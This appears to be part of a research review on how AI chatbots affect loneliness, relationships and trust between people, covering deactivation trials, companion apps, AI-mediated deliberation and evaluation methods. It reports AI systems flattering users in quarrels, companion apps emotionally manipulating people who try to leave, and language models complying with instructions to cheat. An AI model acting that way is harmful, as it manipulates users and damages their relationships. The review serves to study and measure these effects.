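| Lonely people use AI more | Users are lonelier | Loneliness rises before use rises | Nothing changes |

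A single survey cannot show whether AI makes people lonely or lonely people turn to AI, because users would be lonelier in both cases. Repeated surveys help by showing whether AI use or loneliness changed first. However, another event, such as a move to a new city, could increase someone's use of AI in one month and their loneliness in the next.

Random assignment solves this problem because chance decides who uses AI. But a trial only shows how AI affected the people who took part, while the trial lasted, compared with whatever the comparison group was doing. All three explanations may also be true, each for different people, and their effects may cancel out in the average.

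### Two weeks without AI assistants

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the best test so far of the effects of everyday use. The researchers randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked the assistants' websites, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT histories for messages sent from other devices.

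Few of these people used AI mainly for company. About 84 per cent said productivity was their most frequent use, and only 3.2 per cent of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection.

Average loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations of the starting scores more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group (β = −0.10). If loneliness scores follow a bell curve, a fall of that size would move someone from the middle of the distribution to about the 46th percentile.

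Two weeks after participants could use AI again, the difference was larger (β = −0.16), but this does not show that the benefit grew. Only 442 people answered the follow-up survey, and the researchers calculated the estimate differently. The published p-values also imply that the true reduction was probably between 0.01 and 0.19 at first and between 0.03 and 0.30 at the follow-up, and these ranges largely overlap.

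The 14-day group also reported more in-person contact (β = 0.18) and slightly more social support (β = 0.10), with no clear change in how long they worked. These results count against the idea that AI mostly frees time for friends, because giving it up should then have left people with less time to socialise.

In about 8 per cent of the written answers, participants mentioned turning to people for things they would otherwise have asked an AI, such as asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas, while 42 per cent of answers reported little or no change in their social lives. Participants who had used AI for more minutes a day did not benefit more from stopping, but those with older ChatGPT accounts did. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI may become part of people's routines over time. If so, its effects may depend more on which habits it replaces than on how many minutes a day people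 use it.

The researchers recruited only people who would give up AI for $40 a week. People whose jobs depend on it, or who rely on it for comfort at night, might well have refused, so the results may not apply to them.

The researchers also could not hide the treatment from participants, as a drug trial does with a dummy pill, because people know whether they are using ChatGPT. Participants who gave it up for two weeks may have expected to feel more connected, and that expectation may have led them to report feeling that way or to go out more. The one-day group was meant to reduce this problem by having everyone give up AI for a while, but two weeks is a much bigger sacrifice. The study measured both loneliness and contact only through participants' own reports.

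Dropout also differed between the groups. In the 14-day group, where participants could earn an $80 bonus, 86 per cent completed the final survey, compared with 74 per cent in the one-day group, where the bonus was $5.71. The researchers got similar results when they adjusted for this, but they could adjust only for characteristics they had recorded. They had also planned the study to detect an effect of at least 0.3, three times the one they found. When a study is too small to detect an effect reliably, a statistically significant result is more likely to be an overestimate, although measuring people repeatedly reduces this problem.

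The experiment is therefore decent evidence that practical use of AI displaces some human contact, at least among people willing to stop using it. The effect on loneliness was small, and the researchers found no clear effect on participants' mood or general well-being.

### What other studies found

Other experiments gave people AI instead of taking it away. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which researchers at MIT and OpenAI had participants talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers assigned each participant to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. Because everyone used ChatGPT, the trial could compare ways of using it but not the effects of using it with those of not using it.

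*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) did have a group without AI. Half the participants chatted for ten minutes a day with Replika, a companionship app, and the others played word games on the New York Times website or app.

Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues asked first-term university students to either text a randomly chosen fellow student, chat with a supportive AI "friend", or write a one-sentence journal entry every day. The result is the title of Li's thesis on the experiment, *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*.

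*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result. In one experiment, people talked to a chatbot or a person, watched YouTube, or did nothing, and rated their loneliness before and after.

Two research teams followed people who were free to use AI as they liked. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters.

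| Study | Design | People | Duration | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Random: give up AI for 14 days or one | 625 | 2 weeks, plus a survey 2 weeks later | Less loneliness and more contact after 14 days without AI |
| Fang and colleagues | Random: nine ways of using ChatGPT | 981 | 4 weeks | Heavier users were lonelier, but they chose how much to use it |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Random: Replika or word games | 183, of whom 155 finished | 3 weeks | No overall difference in loneliness or social health |
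| Li | Random: human peer, chatbot or journal | 296 | 2 weeks | Only texting a peer reduced loneliness |
| De Freitas and colleagues | Random: chatbot, person, YouTube or nothing | 601 in one experiment | One session; a week in another experiment | Short-term relief, similar to talking to a person |
| Folk and Dunn | Four surveys | More than 2,000 | 12 months | More social use of chatbots predicted more loneliness on one of two measures |
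| Zhang and colleagues | Two surveys | 1,182, then 439 | About 12 months | Sustained use went with less time with people and lower well-being |

### Why the results differ

The disagreement is partly about how long the effect lasts. A conversation can make someone feel less lonely for an hour but make no difference a month later. De Freitas (2026) reviews this research, including his own, in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, and says that the relief recurred during a week of daily use but did not build up. This is compatible with the finding that students who chatted for two weeks were no less lonely afterward than students who kept a journal.

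A chatbot's measured benefit also depends on what it is compared with. A chatbot relieved loneliness more than YouTube did, but it helped students less than a human peer did. Texting the peer reduced loneliness by about 9 per cent, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. It is less clear why a person and a chatbot gave similar relief in the single session. One explanation is that a stranger in an online experiment disappears afterwards, whereas a fellow student may become a friend. De Freitas adds that the students had met their partners briefly in person, and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. The trial may therefore overstate the benefit of texting a person rather than a chatbot when the two people never meet. But the chance of meeting is one advantage a person has over a chatbot.

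Some trials were also too small to detect a modest effect. With 78 people in the Replika group and 77 in the word-game group, a simple comparison would have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations. It would probably have missed an effect of 0.10, like the one from giving up AI. The result is good evidence against a large effect from ten minutes of use a day, but little evidence about a small one.

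The Replika trial found one difference between the groups. After one and two weeks, the chatbot group expressed more desire for company than the word-game group, but the difference had gone by the third week. Wanting company could lead someone to phone a friend or to open the app again, and the trial does not establish which.

In the MIT and OpenAI trial, researchers assigned how people used ChatGPT but not for how long, which makes the results easy to misread. Participants averaged about five minutes a day, and one averaged nearly 28. Those who talked for longer ended up lonelier and spent less time with others, even after the researchers adjusted for how lonely and sociable they were at the start. But someone who lost a friend in the second week, for example, might both feel lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more. Average loneliness and socialising both fell slightly during the trial, but every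 group used AI, so the researchers could not rule out other causes, such as the holidays.

That trial's comparison of voice and text has a similar problem. After adjusting for time spent, participants who used voice were very slightly less lonely than those who typed. But the more expressive voice led people to talk for longer, 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4 for text. If talking for longer increases loneliness, adjusting for time leaves part of the harm that the voice causes out of the estimate.

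The year-long surveys cover a more realistic period than a trial but are worse at separating cause from coincidence. Folk and Dunn found that increases in social chatbot use predicted more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, they found only the reverse, that people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn says the first finding suggests that turning to AI may worsen loneliness. This is possible, but the finding depends on which questions the researchers asked, so the evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots looks firmer.

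Zhang and colleagues tested whether chatbot use displaces time with people. Users who engaged more intensively with Character.AI at the second survey spent less time with people in person (−0.17 in standardised units), and people who spent more time with others had higher well-being (about 0.14). Multiplying these gives a tiny estimated link between intensive use and lower well-being through reduced time with people (−0.02). The direction of causation is uncertain because the researchers measured time with people only in the second survey. For example, a user whose best friend has moved away might see fewer people first and talk to the chatbot more afterwards. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not return for the second survey, and heavy users were among the least likely to return.

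These studies support a combination of the three explanations. Lonely people seem to seek out chatbots, which can comfort them for a while. The studies show little sign that this comfort lasts, and some evidence that AI displaces contact with people. But it would be wrong to combine the results into one verdict on AI, because it may affect an established user asking for recipes quite differently from a new user confiding in Replika.

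### Flattering answers and quarrels

AI can also affect a relationship through the advice it gives. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026) reports a May 2026 survey in which 27 per cent of American adults said they used AI for social, emotional or personal purposes. Of these, 53 per cent used it for advice on difficult situations with other people. A user might tell an assistant that her flatmate is selfish about the washing-up, and the assistant, which has only her account, might agree.

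Researchers call an AI's tendency to affirm whatever the user thinks sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments on its effects in conflicts between people. Participants who got flattering answers were less willing to take steps to repair the conflict than those who got answers without flattery, by 28 per cent when they considered a hypothetical chat and by 10 per cent when they chatted with the AI themselves. The live chat is the better guide to ordinary use, but both experiments measured participants' intentions, not whether they apologised.

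The flattering answers were less likely to mention the other person or discuss their point of view, which may explain part of the effect. Participants still rated those answers better, trusted the AI more and were more likely to want to use it again.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Participants either discussed personal matters every other day with one of three AIs or used none of them. One AI agreed with its users, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. All three had the same instructions about tone and style, so the researchers could separate the effects of agreement from those of friendliness.

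By the end, people with the flattering AI rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral one, though they spent no less time with others. This harm differs from displacement, since Nadia might see her friends as often as before but enjoy it slightly less.

The likely reason is that people start comparing their friends with the AI, and friends are at a disadvantage because they have their own opinions and get tired. Participants felt more understood by people than by the AI, by 0.56 points if they had used the neutral AI but only 0.13 points if they had used the flattering one. In a separate experiment, people who had just talked to a flattering AI expected to need more effort to make themselves understood by a friend, partner or relative.

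These results indicate that a flattering AI can make people feel understood, which complicates the psychologist Nicholas Epley's claim to Fortune (2026) that talking to a chatbot does not give people the sense of being known by another person. But the feeling did not bring the benefits it usually brings between people. For instance, participants did not feel more understood by others or become humbler about their own opinions.

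The evidence on quarrels is mixed. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one conversation with a flattering AI did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with a neutral AI. People may become less willing to make peace without thinking any worse of their opponent, perhaps because they feel they have already talked it through. Or the effect on willingness may depend on how strongly the AI flatters. Researchers could find out by measuring both outcomes in the same experiment and asking participants a few weeks later whether the quarrel was over.

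### Gallup's survey of young people

The polling company Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that 68 per cent had asked AI for advice and 33 per cent had used it as a companion. About 93 per cent had at least one strong in-person friendship, so many of those who used AI as a companion must also have had one.

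Young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier than others. Gallup's researchers warn that they cannot tell whether loneliness led these people to AI, AI changed their social lives, or something else explains both. *New youth study points beyond phones in New York's mental health debate* (2026) reports that well-being was more strongly linked to safety at home, household finances and supportive relationships than to online habits. These circumstances could plausibly explain both the loneliness and the AI use. For example, a teenager who is afraid at home may be lonely and also prefer to confide in a chatbot, and taking the chatbot away would not make her home safe.

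The survey also shows why developers should be careful with users' own reports of what helps. Six in ten respondents often or always scrolled through online content when they were lonely, and they rated it about as helpful as others rated spending time with someone in person. Yet people with strong in-person friendships tended to be less lonely, while the quality of online-only friendships made no comparable difference. Scrolling may help in the moment, as a chatbot can, without changing how lonely someone generally is.

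### What a developer should measure

Before launch, a developer can test for flattery by adapting the paired audit. It would describe a quarrel between Nadia and her flatmate twice, once from each side, with the same facts in both versions. If each response favours whoever is asking, the model is flattering users. The developer should also count how often responses raise the other person's point of view, and record how the model responds when a user says goodbye.

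These tests show how the model behaves but not what happens to its users. For that, the developer needs a trial that includes a group without the product. The number of people needed in each group, for a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations, is roughly

n = 2 × (2.8 / d)²

Detecting an effect of 0.10 takes about 1,570 people in each group. If a survey at the start predicts people's final loneliness with a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for it reduces the number to about 570. A large AI company can easily afford this. It should run the trial for months if it can, because studies so far suggest that people's feelings after one conversation are a poor guide to later effects.

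The outcomes should include loneliness, time spent with people in person, satisfaction with that time, and how often participants asked another person for help. Asking users whether the product has improved their relationships is not enough. In the Replika trial, people who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported a more positive effect on their relationships, but their scores on a separate scale of social health were no different. Measuring how close users feel to the AI is not enough either. In a survey of 467 people who used AI socially, those with the closest bonds to it felt much more cared for and connected but differed little in loneliness (Sahandi and Banks, 2026, *Self-Expansion Through AI*).

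An average can hide serious harm. If one user in ten became lonelier by a full standard deviation and nobody else changed, the average effect would be only 0.10 standard deviations. The developer should therefore plan to report results separately for people who start out lonely or have few close ties. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes lower well-being among people with small social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions. That finding is correlational, but it is a reason to check these users first. Equity is another, because seeing less of a friend is a greater loss for someone who has only one than for someone who has many.

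After launch, the developer can give a new feature, such as a more expressive voice, to a random selection of consenting users and survey all the consenting users for some months. It should invite some of them to bring in a partner, relative or flatmate, who would answer separately. Zhang and colleagues point out that when someone turns to an AI companion, the people around them also lose company and support. A survey of users alone would miss that loss. The survey questions are intrusive, so an outside research group should hold the answers and give the developer only totals.

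Time spent with a chatbot should not count as success, because someone who talks to it for three hours every evening may be enjoying it or may have nobody else to talk to.

### Design choices that the evidence supports

The case for reducing flattery is strongest, because the evidence comes from randomised experiments and covers both quarrels and satisfaction with other people. A model can flatter less without becoming cold. For example, it can acknowledge that Nadia is upset without agreeing that her flatmate is selfish, and it could then ask how the flatmate might describe the same week. This approach is compatible with De Freitas's recommendation to keep features such as validation and empathic responses, even though that recommendation seems to conflict with the findings on flattery.

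Companion apps should also let people leave. De Freitas describes an audit of five major companion platforms, all of which used emotional manipulation when people tried to end a conversation. One message read, "I exist solely for you, remember?" In an experiment, such tactics made people stay longer. De Freitas suggests that they exploit the wish to look after someone in distress, so users may give an app the care they would have given to people. Nobody has tested whether users divert care in this way, but even without that evidence, companies should not make them feel guilty for leaving.

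Developers can also adjust how strongly a model tries to form a relationship. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues did this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) by adding a signal of varying strength to the model's internal activity. They randomly assigned people to versions that sought or avoided a relationship, and tracked how people responded over 20 daily sessions. A developer could use this method to compare people's responses to several strengths before choosing one, instead of picking whichever keeps people talking longest.

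The evidence for other measures is weaker. Zhao and colleagues want assistants to support contact between people, which follows from their results, but they did not test such an assistant. Users would soon find it unbearable if an assistant suggested calling a parent every time they asked a cooking question. The suggestion might work better when a user brings up the same quarrel for the third time, and a developer could test that. Daily time limits have little support so far, because heavy use is only correlated with loneliness and heavier users did not benefit more from giving up AI.

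A company may object that many people like flattery and are entitled to choose it. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three of their AIs, 54.6 per cent preferred the flattering one, often because they felt it understood them best or found it easiest to talk to. Adults can reasonably make that choice, but these people made it after short conversations, without knowing what three weeks of flattery might do. A developer could make a more balanced style the default and offer the flattering one as an option, with a plain description of those results. Nadia could then decide for herself, although her flatmate would still have no say.

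## Checking effects on trust and cooperation between people

AI can affect trust between people who know each other, like Nadia and her flatmate, and also between people who hardly know each other, such as neighbours on the same stairwell or supporters of rival parties.

Robert Putnam, an American political scientist, calls ties between people who are alike "bonding" and ties between people from different groups "bridging". A newcomer uses a bonding tie when she borrows money from a cousin, and a bridging tie when she hears about a job from a settled resident at the school gate.

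Suppose a town has a neighbourhood app that uses AI to decide which posts each person sees first. Settled residents mostly reply to one another, so the app shows them more of one another's posts. They lend each other ladders and complain together about how newcomers park, and may grow closer to each other and more hostile to newcomers. A translation tool could have the opposite effect. It could help newcomers make friends outside their own group, but they may also see less of a neighbour who used to interpret for them. A survey that measured only how much people trust others in the town could miss these changes, because the gains and losses could cancel out.

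### Drafting statements for people who disagree

AI can help people with opposing views agree on a text. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested a system they named the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. He proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions.

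More than 5,700 people in the UK, typically in groups of five, discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person wrote a short opinion in private. One language model drafted many group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predictions to hold a simulated election among the drafts. Members then ranked the best drafts, criticised the winner in private and ranked the revised versions. They knew that an algorithm had written the statements.

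To compare the machine with people, the researchers picked one member at random from each of 75 groups to act as mediator, and paid them a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Members preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. They also endorsed it more strongly, even after the researchers allowed for its greater length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no fairer as summaries. The human mediators had some training but were not professionals, so the machine might not beat an experienced mediator. The machine drafted its statements in seconds, while the human mediators took several minutes.

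The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side. If four of five members want a lower voting age, agreement is 80 − 20, or 60 points. Agreement rose by about 8 points on average. In one set of groups, the share of groups that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Agreement did not change in 75 other groups, whose members only read and rated one another's opinions. However, views also converged when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, so the benefit may come from having a mediator rather than from AI.

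Participants in the experiment never spoke to each other. This may have made them more candid, but *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that it leaves little room for trust, empathy and reciprocity to develop. The experiment is therefore good evidence that AI can help people agree on a text, but not that they would trust each other more afterwards.

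The follow-up also describes an equity problem. A model may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English, and would then misrepresent their votes in the simulated election. Organisers could let participants see and correct the predictions.

Larger groups would make the statements harder to check, because nobody can easily tell whether a paragraph reflects 1,000 opinions or includes some the model invented. Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables in clusters of ten. Residents could inspect the statements at every level, but this still needs testing with real groups.

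People may also be less willing to join a deliberation if it uses AI. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study that found this, especially among people who were sceptical of AI. A town that used AI in its deliberations could therefore end up with broad agreement among the residents who were least likely to object.

### Whether such agreement is shallow or steered

Critics may suspect that the machine leads people towards its own views. In an online citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to resemble the UK population, every group discussed the same nine questions, and on five of them views shifted in a consistent direction across groups. For example, the share of participants who wanted to make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent.

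Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups moved more towards a position when the machine's statements leaned that way. The estimated link was in that direction, but chance alone would produce one at least that strong about 15 per cent of the time. The check also depends on the statements leaning further in some groups than in others, so it could miss a slant that was the same in every group. An organiser could look for such a slant by giving the same opinions to several models and comparing the drafts.

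There is better evidence that the machine did not simply side with the majority. Minority opinions made up 29 per cent of the total on average, and their weight was 29 per cent in the first statements and about 36 per cent after members had criticised those statements. Even so, participants' own views moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

A deeper objection is that agreement is the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in deliberation, and that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can set out a range of views, and that people may endorse it as a fair record of where they still disagree. This is a good reply if organisers ask for such a record, but it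 is weaker for a system that picks whichever statement it expects people to like most.

Shallow agreement can still be useful. Newcomers and settled residents who agree on a parking plan do not have to like each other. But if the plan depends on people moving their cars when a neighbour asks, they also need some goodwill. The town could use the machine's draft to open a meeting, where residents would argue about it in person. *Habermolt* (2026) instead describes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf to save them time. That could make agreement easier to reach, but residents would have even less reason to meet.

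### Reordering a social media feed

AI can also change how people feel about political opponents they never talk to. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to rearrange the feeds of 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans on the social network X. A language model checked political posts for eight signs of hostility, such as opposition to cooperation between the parties, and classed those with at least four as hostile. For a week, some participants saw hostile posts much further down their feeds, while others saw extra ones that matched their own politics. Each group had a comparison group whose feeds stayed the same.

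Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing fewer hostile posts made them 2.11 degrees warmer than the comparison group, and seeing more made them 2.48 degrees colder. The researchers equate each change with at least three years of the long-term trend in hostility between American parties. That comparison makes a small effect sound large, because nobody knows whether it would last. The 2.11-degree estimate is also imprecise, with a plausible range from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. Participants felt less angry and sad while scrolling through the calmer feed, but their emotions did not differ significantly in the survey after the experiment.

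About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience, so few could have guessed what answers the researchers hoped for. The changes also had no significant effect on how long people used X or how often they shared posts, which suggests that a platform could make them without losing much business. But the experiment measured feelings, and someone who feels 2 degrees warmer towards Republicans may be no more likely to cooperate with them.

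The objection about steering applies here too, because whoever defines "hostile" decides which political posts millions of people see. A platform could reduce this problem by publishing its definition and letting users turn the reordering off. The people in this experiment had agreed to take part.

### Messages that AI helps to write

Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, asked 219 pairs of people to discuss a policy issue by text. Some participants, chosen at random, could use "smart replies", short responses suggested by software. People rated their partners as more cooperative and felt closer to them when the partners used more of these replies. But the more people suspected a partner of using smart replies, the worse they rated that partner.

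Suspicion was only weakly correlated with actual use (0.22), so some people got worse ratings for something they had not done. A poor impression could also cause suspicion, since someone who finds a partner cold may conclude that software is writing the replies. Many people's inboxes now mix AI-written and human-written messages, and *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), which studies suspicion in Amazon book reviews, cites evidence that AI-written text loses trust when readers believe they are seeing such a mix.

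Disclosing the use of AI can reduce trust. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, describes 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16 per cent when they learned that the professor used AI for grading, and clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20 per cent. Trust still fell when people said that they had used AI only for proofreading or that a human had checked the result. It fell further when somebody else revealed the AI use than when people disclosed it themselves.

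Schilke and Reimann found the trust penalty again in a later experiment with 94 people, reported in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*. They showed participants a manager's letter dismissing a colleague. Participants who learned that the manager had drafted it with ChatGPT trusted him less, by nearly half a standard deviation. They also considered him less committed and less authentic, and his way of working less typical. A dismissal letter is an extreme case, because people expect a manager to take some trouble over it.

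Paid games between strangers give a different result. In a trust game, player A receives some money and can send part of it to player B. The researchers triple whatever A sends, and B decides how much to give back, so A sends more if she trusts B. In *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency* (Purcell, Jakesch and colleagues, 2025), some B players could use AI to write a message asking for A's trust. Across two experiments with 1,637 people, AI help saved B time and made little or no difference to how much A sent, even when A knew about it. Strangers in a game don't owe each other personal effort, which may explain why A didn't send much less.

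Trust does fall when AI makes people's decisions as well as helping with their wording. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) had people play five games with a partner for money. In one game, people trusted a human partner 74 per cent of the time, but only 62 per cent when they knew that ChatGPT was deciding on the partner's behalf. In another, cooperation fell from 56 to 49 per cent. When people did not know whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding, they behaved much as they did towards a person.

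People can therefore gain by hiding their use of AI, and *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports another benefit of doing so. The researchers collected political opinions that people in the UK had written alone and with AI, then had 802 readers play a trust game with the writers. Readers had 20 pence to allocate and did not know which writers had used AI, but gave about 1.6 pence more to those who had. The difference was largest where AI had most changed how the writer came across.

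AI made writers seem friendlier and less angry, which could improve ties between political opponents, but also more confident and more extreme, which could strain them. Most writers did not want to seem more extreme, yet they edited the AI's text only 23 per cent of the time. Neither warning writers nor telling the model to preserve their position made a clear difference. The researchers then had the model write several versions and chose the one predicted to distort the writer's position least. This cut the exaggeration by more than half, but writers preferred the AI's text to their own in only 49 per cent of cases, down from 59 per cent. A developer that trains its model only on users' preferences would probably not make this change.

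A public office should still disclose its use of AI, because people have a right to know and lose more trust when someone else exposes that use than when the office admits it. Saying exactly what the AI did may help. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod and Cools, 2026), a study of 40 news readers, about two-thirds preferred detailed disclosures, and not every kind of disclosure lowered trust. However, most of this research comes from a few rich countries. The disclosure experiments reviewed in *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) all used American, Dutch or British samples.

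### Delegation and dishonesty

Cooperation also depends on people not cheating when they could. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked people to roll a die in private and report the result, and paid them from one cent for a reported 1 up to six cents for a reported 6. Some people reported the result themselves, while others had a machine report it for them.

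| How participants made the reports | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Gave the machine a rule for each number | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

People seem to cheat more when they can avoid saying exactly what they want. The last figure makes the cheating look worse than it was, because the researchers counted any setting short of full accuracy as at least partial cheating. But the main findings also held when they analysed the size of the reported rolls, and in an experiment where people could choose whether to delegate.

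With written instructions, people did not clearly ask for more cheating from a language model than from a human assistant. But about half of the human assistants refused to cheat fully, although complying would have earned them more, while the models overwhelmingly complied. The models tested were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer ones may behave differently. Explicitly forbidding the particular kind of cheating reduced cheating most, but someone has to foresee each kind.

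People protect others when they refuse to carry out harmful instructions. A landlord who wants to keep newcomers out might hesitate to tell an employee so, and the employee might object. The same landlord could ask software to "find tenants who will fit in" without ever saying that newcomers should be excluded.

*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, however, reports more cooperation when people delegated in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. But even cooperative agents might do harm in the long run. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which people adopt moral AI agents to act for them. Cooperation increases at first, but over time fewer people have cooperative preferences of their own, and demand for the agents falls. Nobody has observed this in a real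 population.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

A system can damage trust through the way it treats people, even if it never writes to anyone. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority wrongly accused parents of fraud and often reclaimed a family's entire benefit over a small mistake or a missing document, which could leave the family tens of thousands of euros in debt. It chose which applications to check using a risk model whose inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

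A fairer model would have spread the checks more evenly, but it would not have prevented most of the harm, because the all-or-nothing repayment rule made small mistakes ruinous no matter how they were found. The country's highest administrative court upheld that rule until 2019.

The false accusations, the debts and the use of nationality are documented, as is the distrust that many affected parents have described publicly. The effect on everyone else's trust in the state is much harder to establish. Political trust in the Netherlands fell in 2021, but there were also lockdowns and a record delay in forming a government that year.

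Distrust may also have spread from one institution to another. The childcare scandal may have contributed to the Participation Council's opposition to Smart Check, even though Amsterdam's welfare office had not run the childcare scheme. The only evidence is the pilot manager's impression, but it suggests that an agency may have to address distrust caused by another agency's conduct.

Damage to relations between groups is mostly inferred. Frequent investigations may stigmatise a group, and a migrant who learns that nationality counted against her might conclude that her Dutch neighbours approve. Both reactions are plausible, but to show that they happened, researchers would have had to ask both groups about each other before and after the affair. An agency introducing a new scoring system can still ask these questions before the system starts and again afterwards.

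### What to measure

Trust games suit this purpose because people risk real money and an evaluator can vary their partners. Suppose residents of the town with the neighbourhood app each receive €10 before the launch and again after it, and play half their games with members of their own group.

| | Sent to own group | Sent to other group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | €5 | €4 | €4.50 |
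| After launch | €6 | €3 | €4.50 |

The average does not show that the gap between newcomers and settled residents has grown from €1 to €3, so the evaluator should also report each group's results.

How much people send also depends on their generosity and willingness to take risks. *Trust Games and Beyond* describes an experiment in which people took the risk 63 per cent of the time when a computer chose the response, but 49 per cent when a person did. Another person received the money either way, so participants apparently disliked the thought of betrayal, though other research has found the opposite pattern. An evaluator should therefore use human partners throughout and change only what is being tested, such as the partner's group. A game with a stranger also cannot show whether people behave differently towards the neighbours they meet every day.

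To check whether newcomers and settled residents mix, the evaluator can ask residents to keep a diary of their conversations for a week. If newcomers make up 10 per cent of the town, settled residents who mixed at random would have about 10 per cent of their conversations with newcomers, so a figure of 2 per cent would suggest separation. The diary should also record who started each conversation and whether the resident would be glad to have another, because a simple count would include arguments.

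The evaluator should count help in both directions. Elizabeth Anderson thinks equality requires people to relate to each other as equals, and settled residents and newcomers may be in contact without doing so if residents always give help and newcomers always receive it. Receiving less help is not always a loss. A newcomer with a translation tool may be relieved that she no longer has to show her medical letters to the woman downstairs. The evaluator should therefore also use the survey to ask respondents whether they have someone to turn to when they need help.

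Public agencies should measure trust in institutions separately from trust between people. An agency can ask people whether they trust it, and can also check whether those who qualify for a benefit still apply for it and whether claimants still report changes in their circumstances.

Where possible, the evaluator should introduce the system in randomly chosen neighbourhoods instead of giving it to randomly chosen individuals. If one resident's app makes him ruder to newcomers, they feel the effect even if they never use it. The disadvantage is that people in the same neighbourhood tend to give similar answers, so each extra person adds less information. The required sample grows by a factor of

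1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of people surveyed in each neighbourhood and ρ is the correlation between their answers. With 20 people and a correlation of 0.05, the evaluator needs 1.95 times as many people. Surveying more neighbourhoods, with fewer people in each, reduces that cost.
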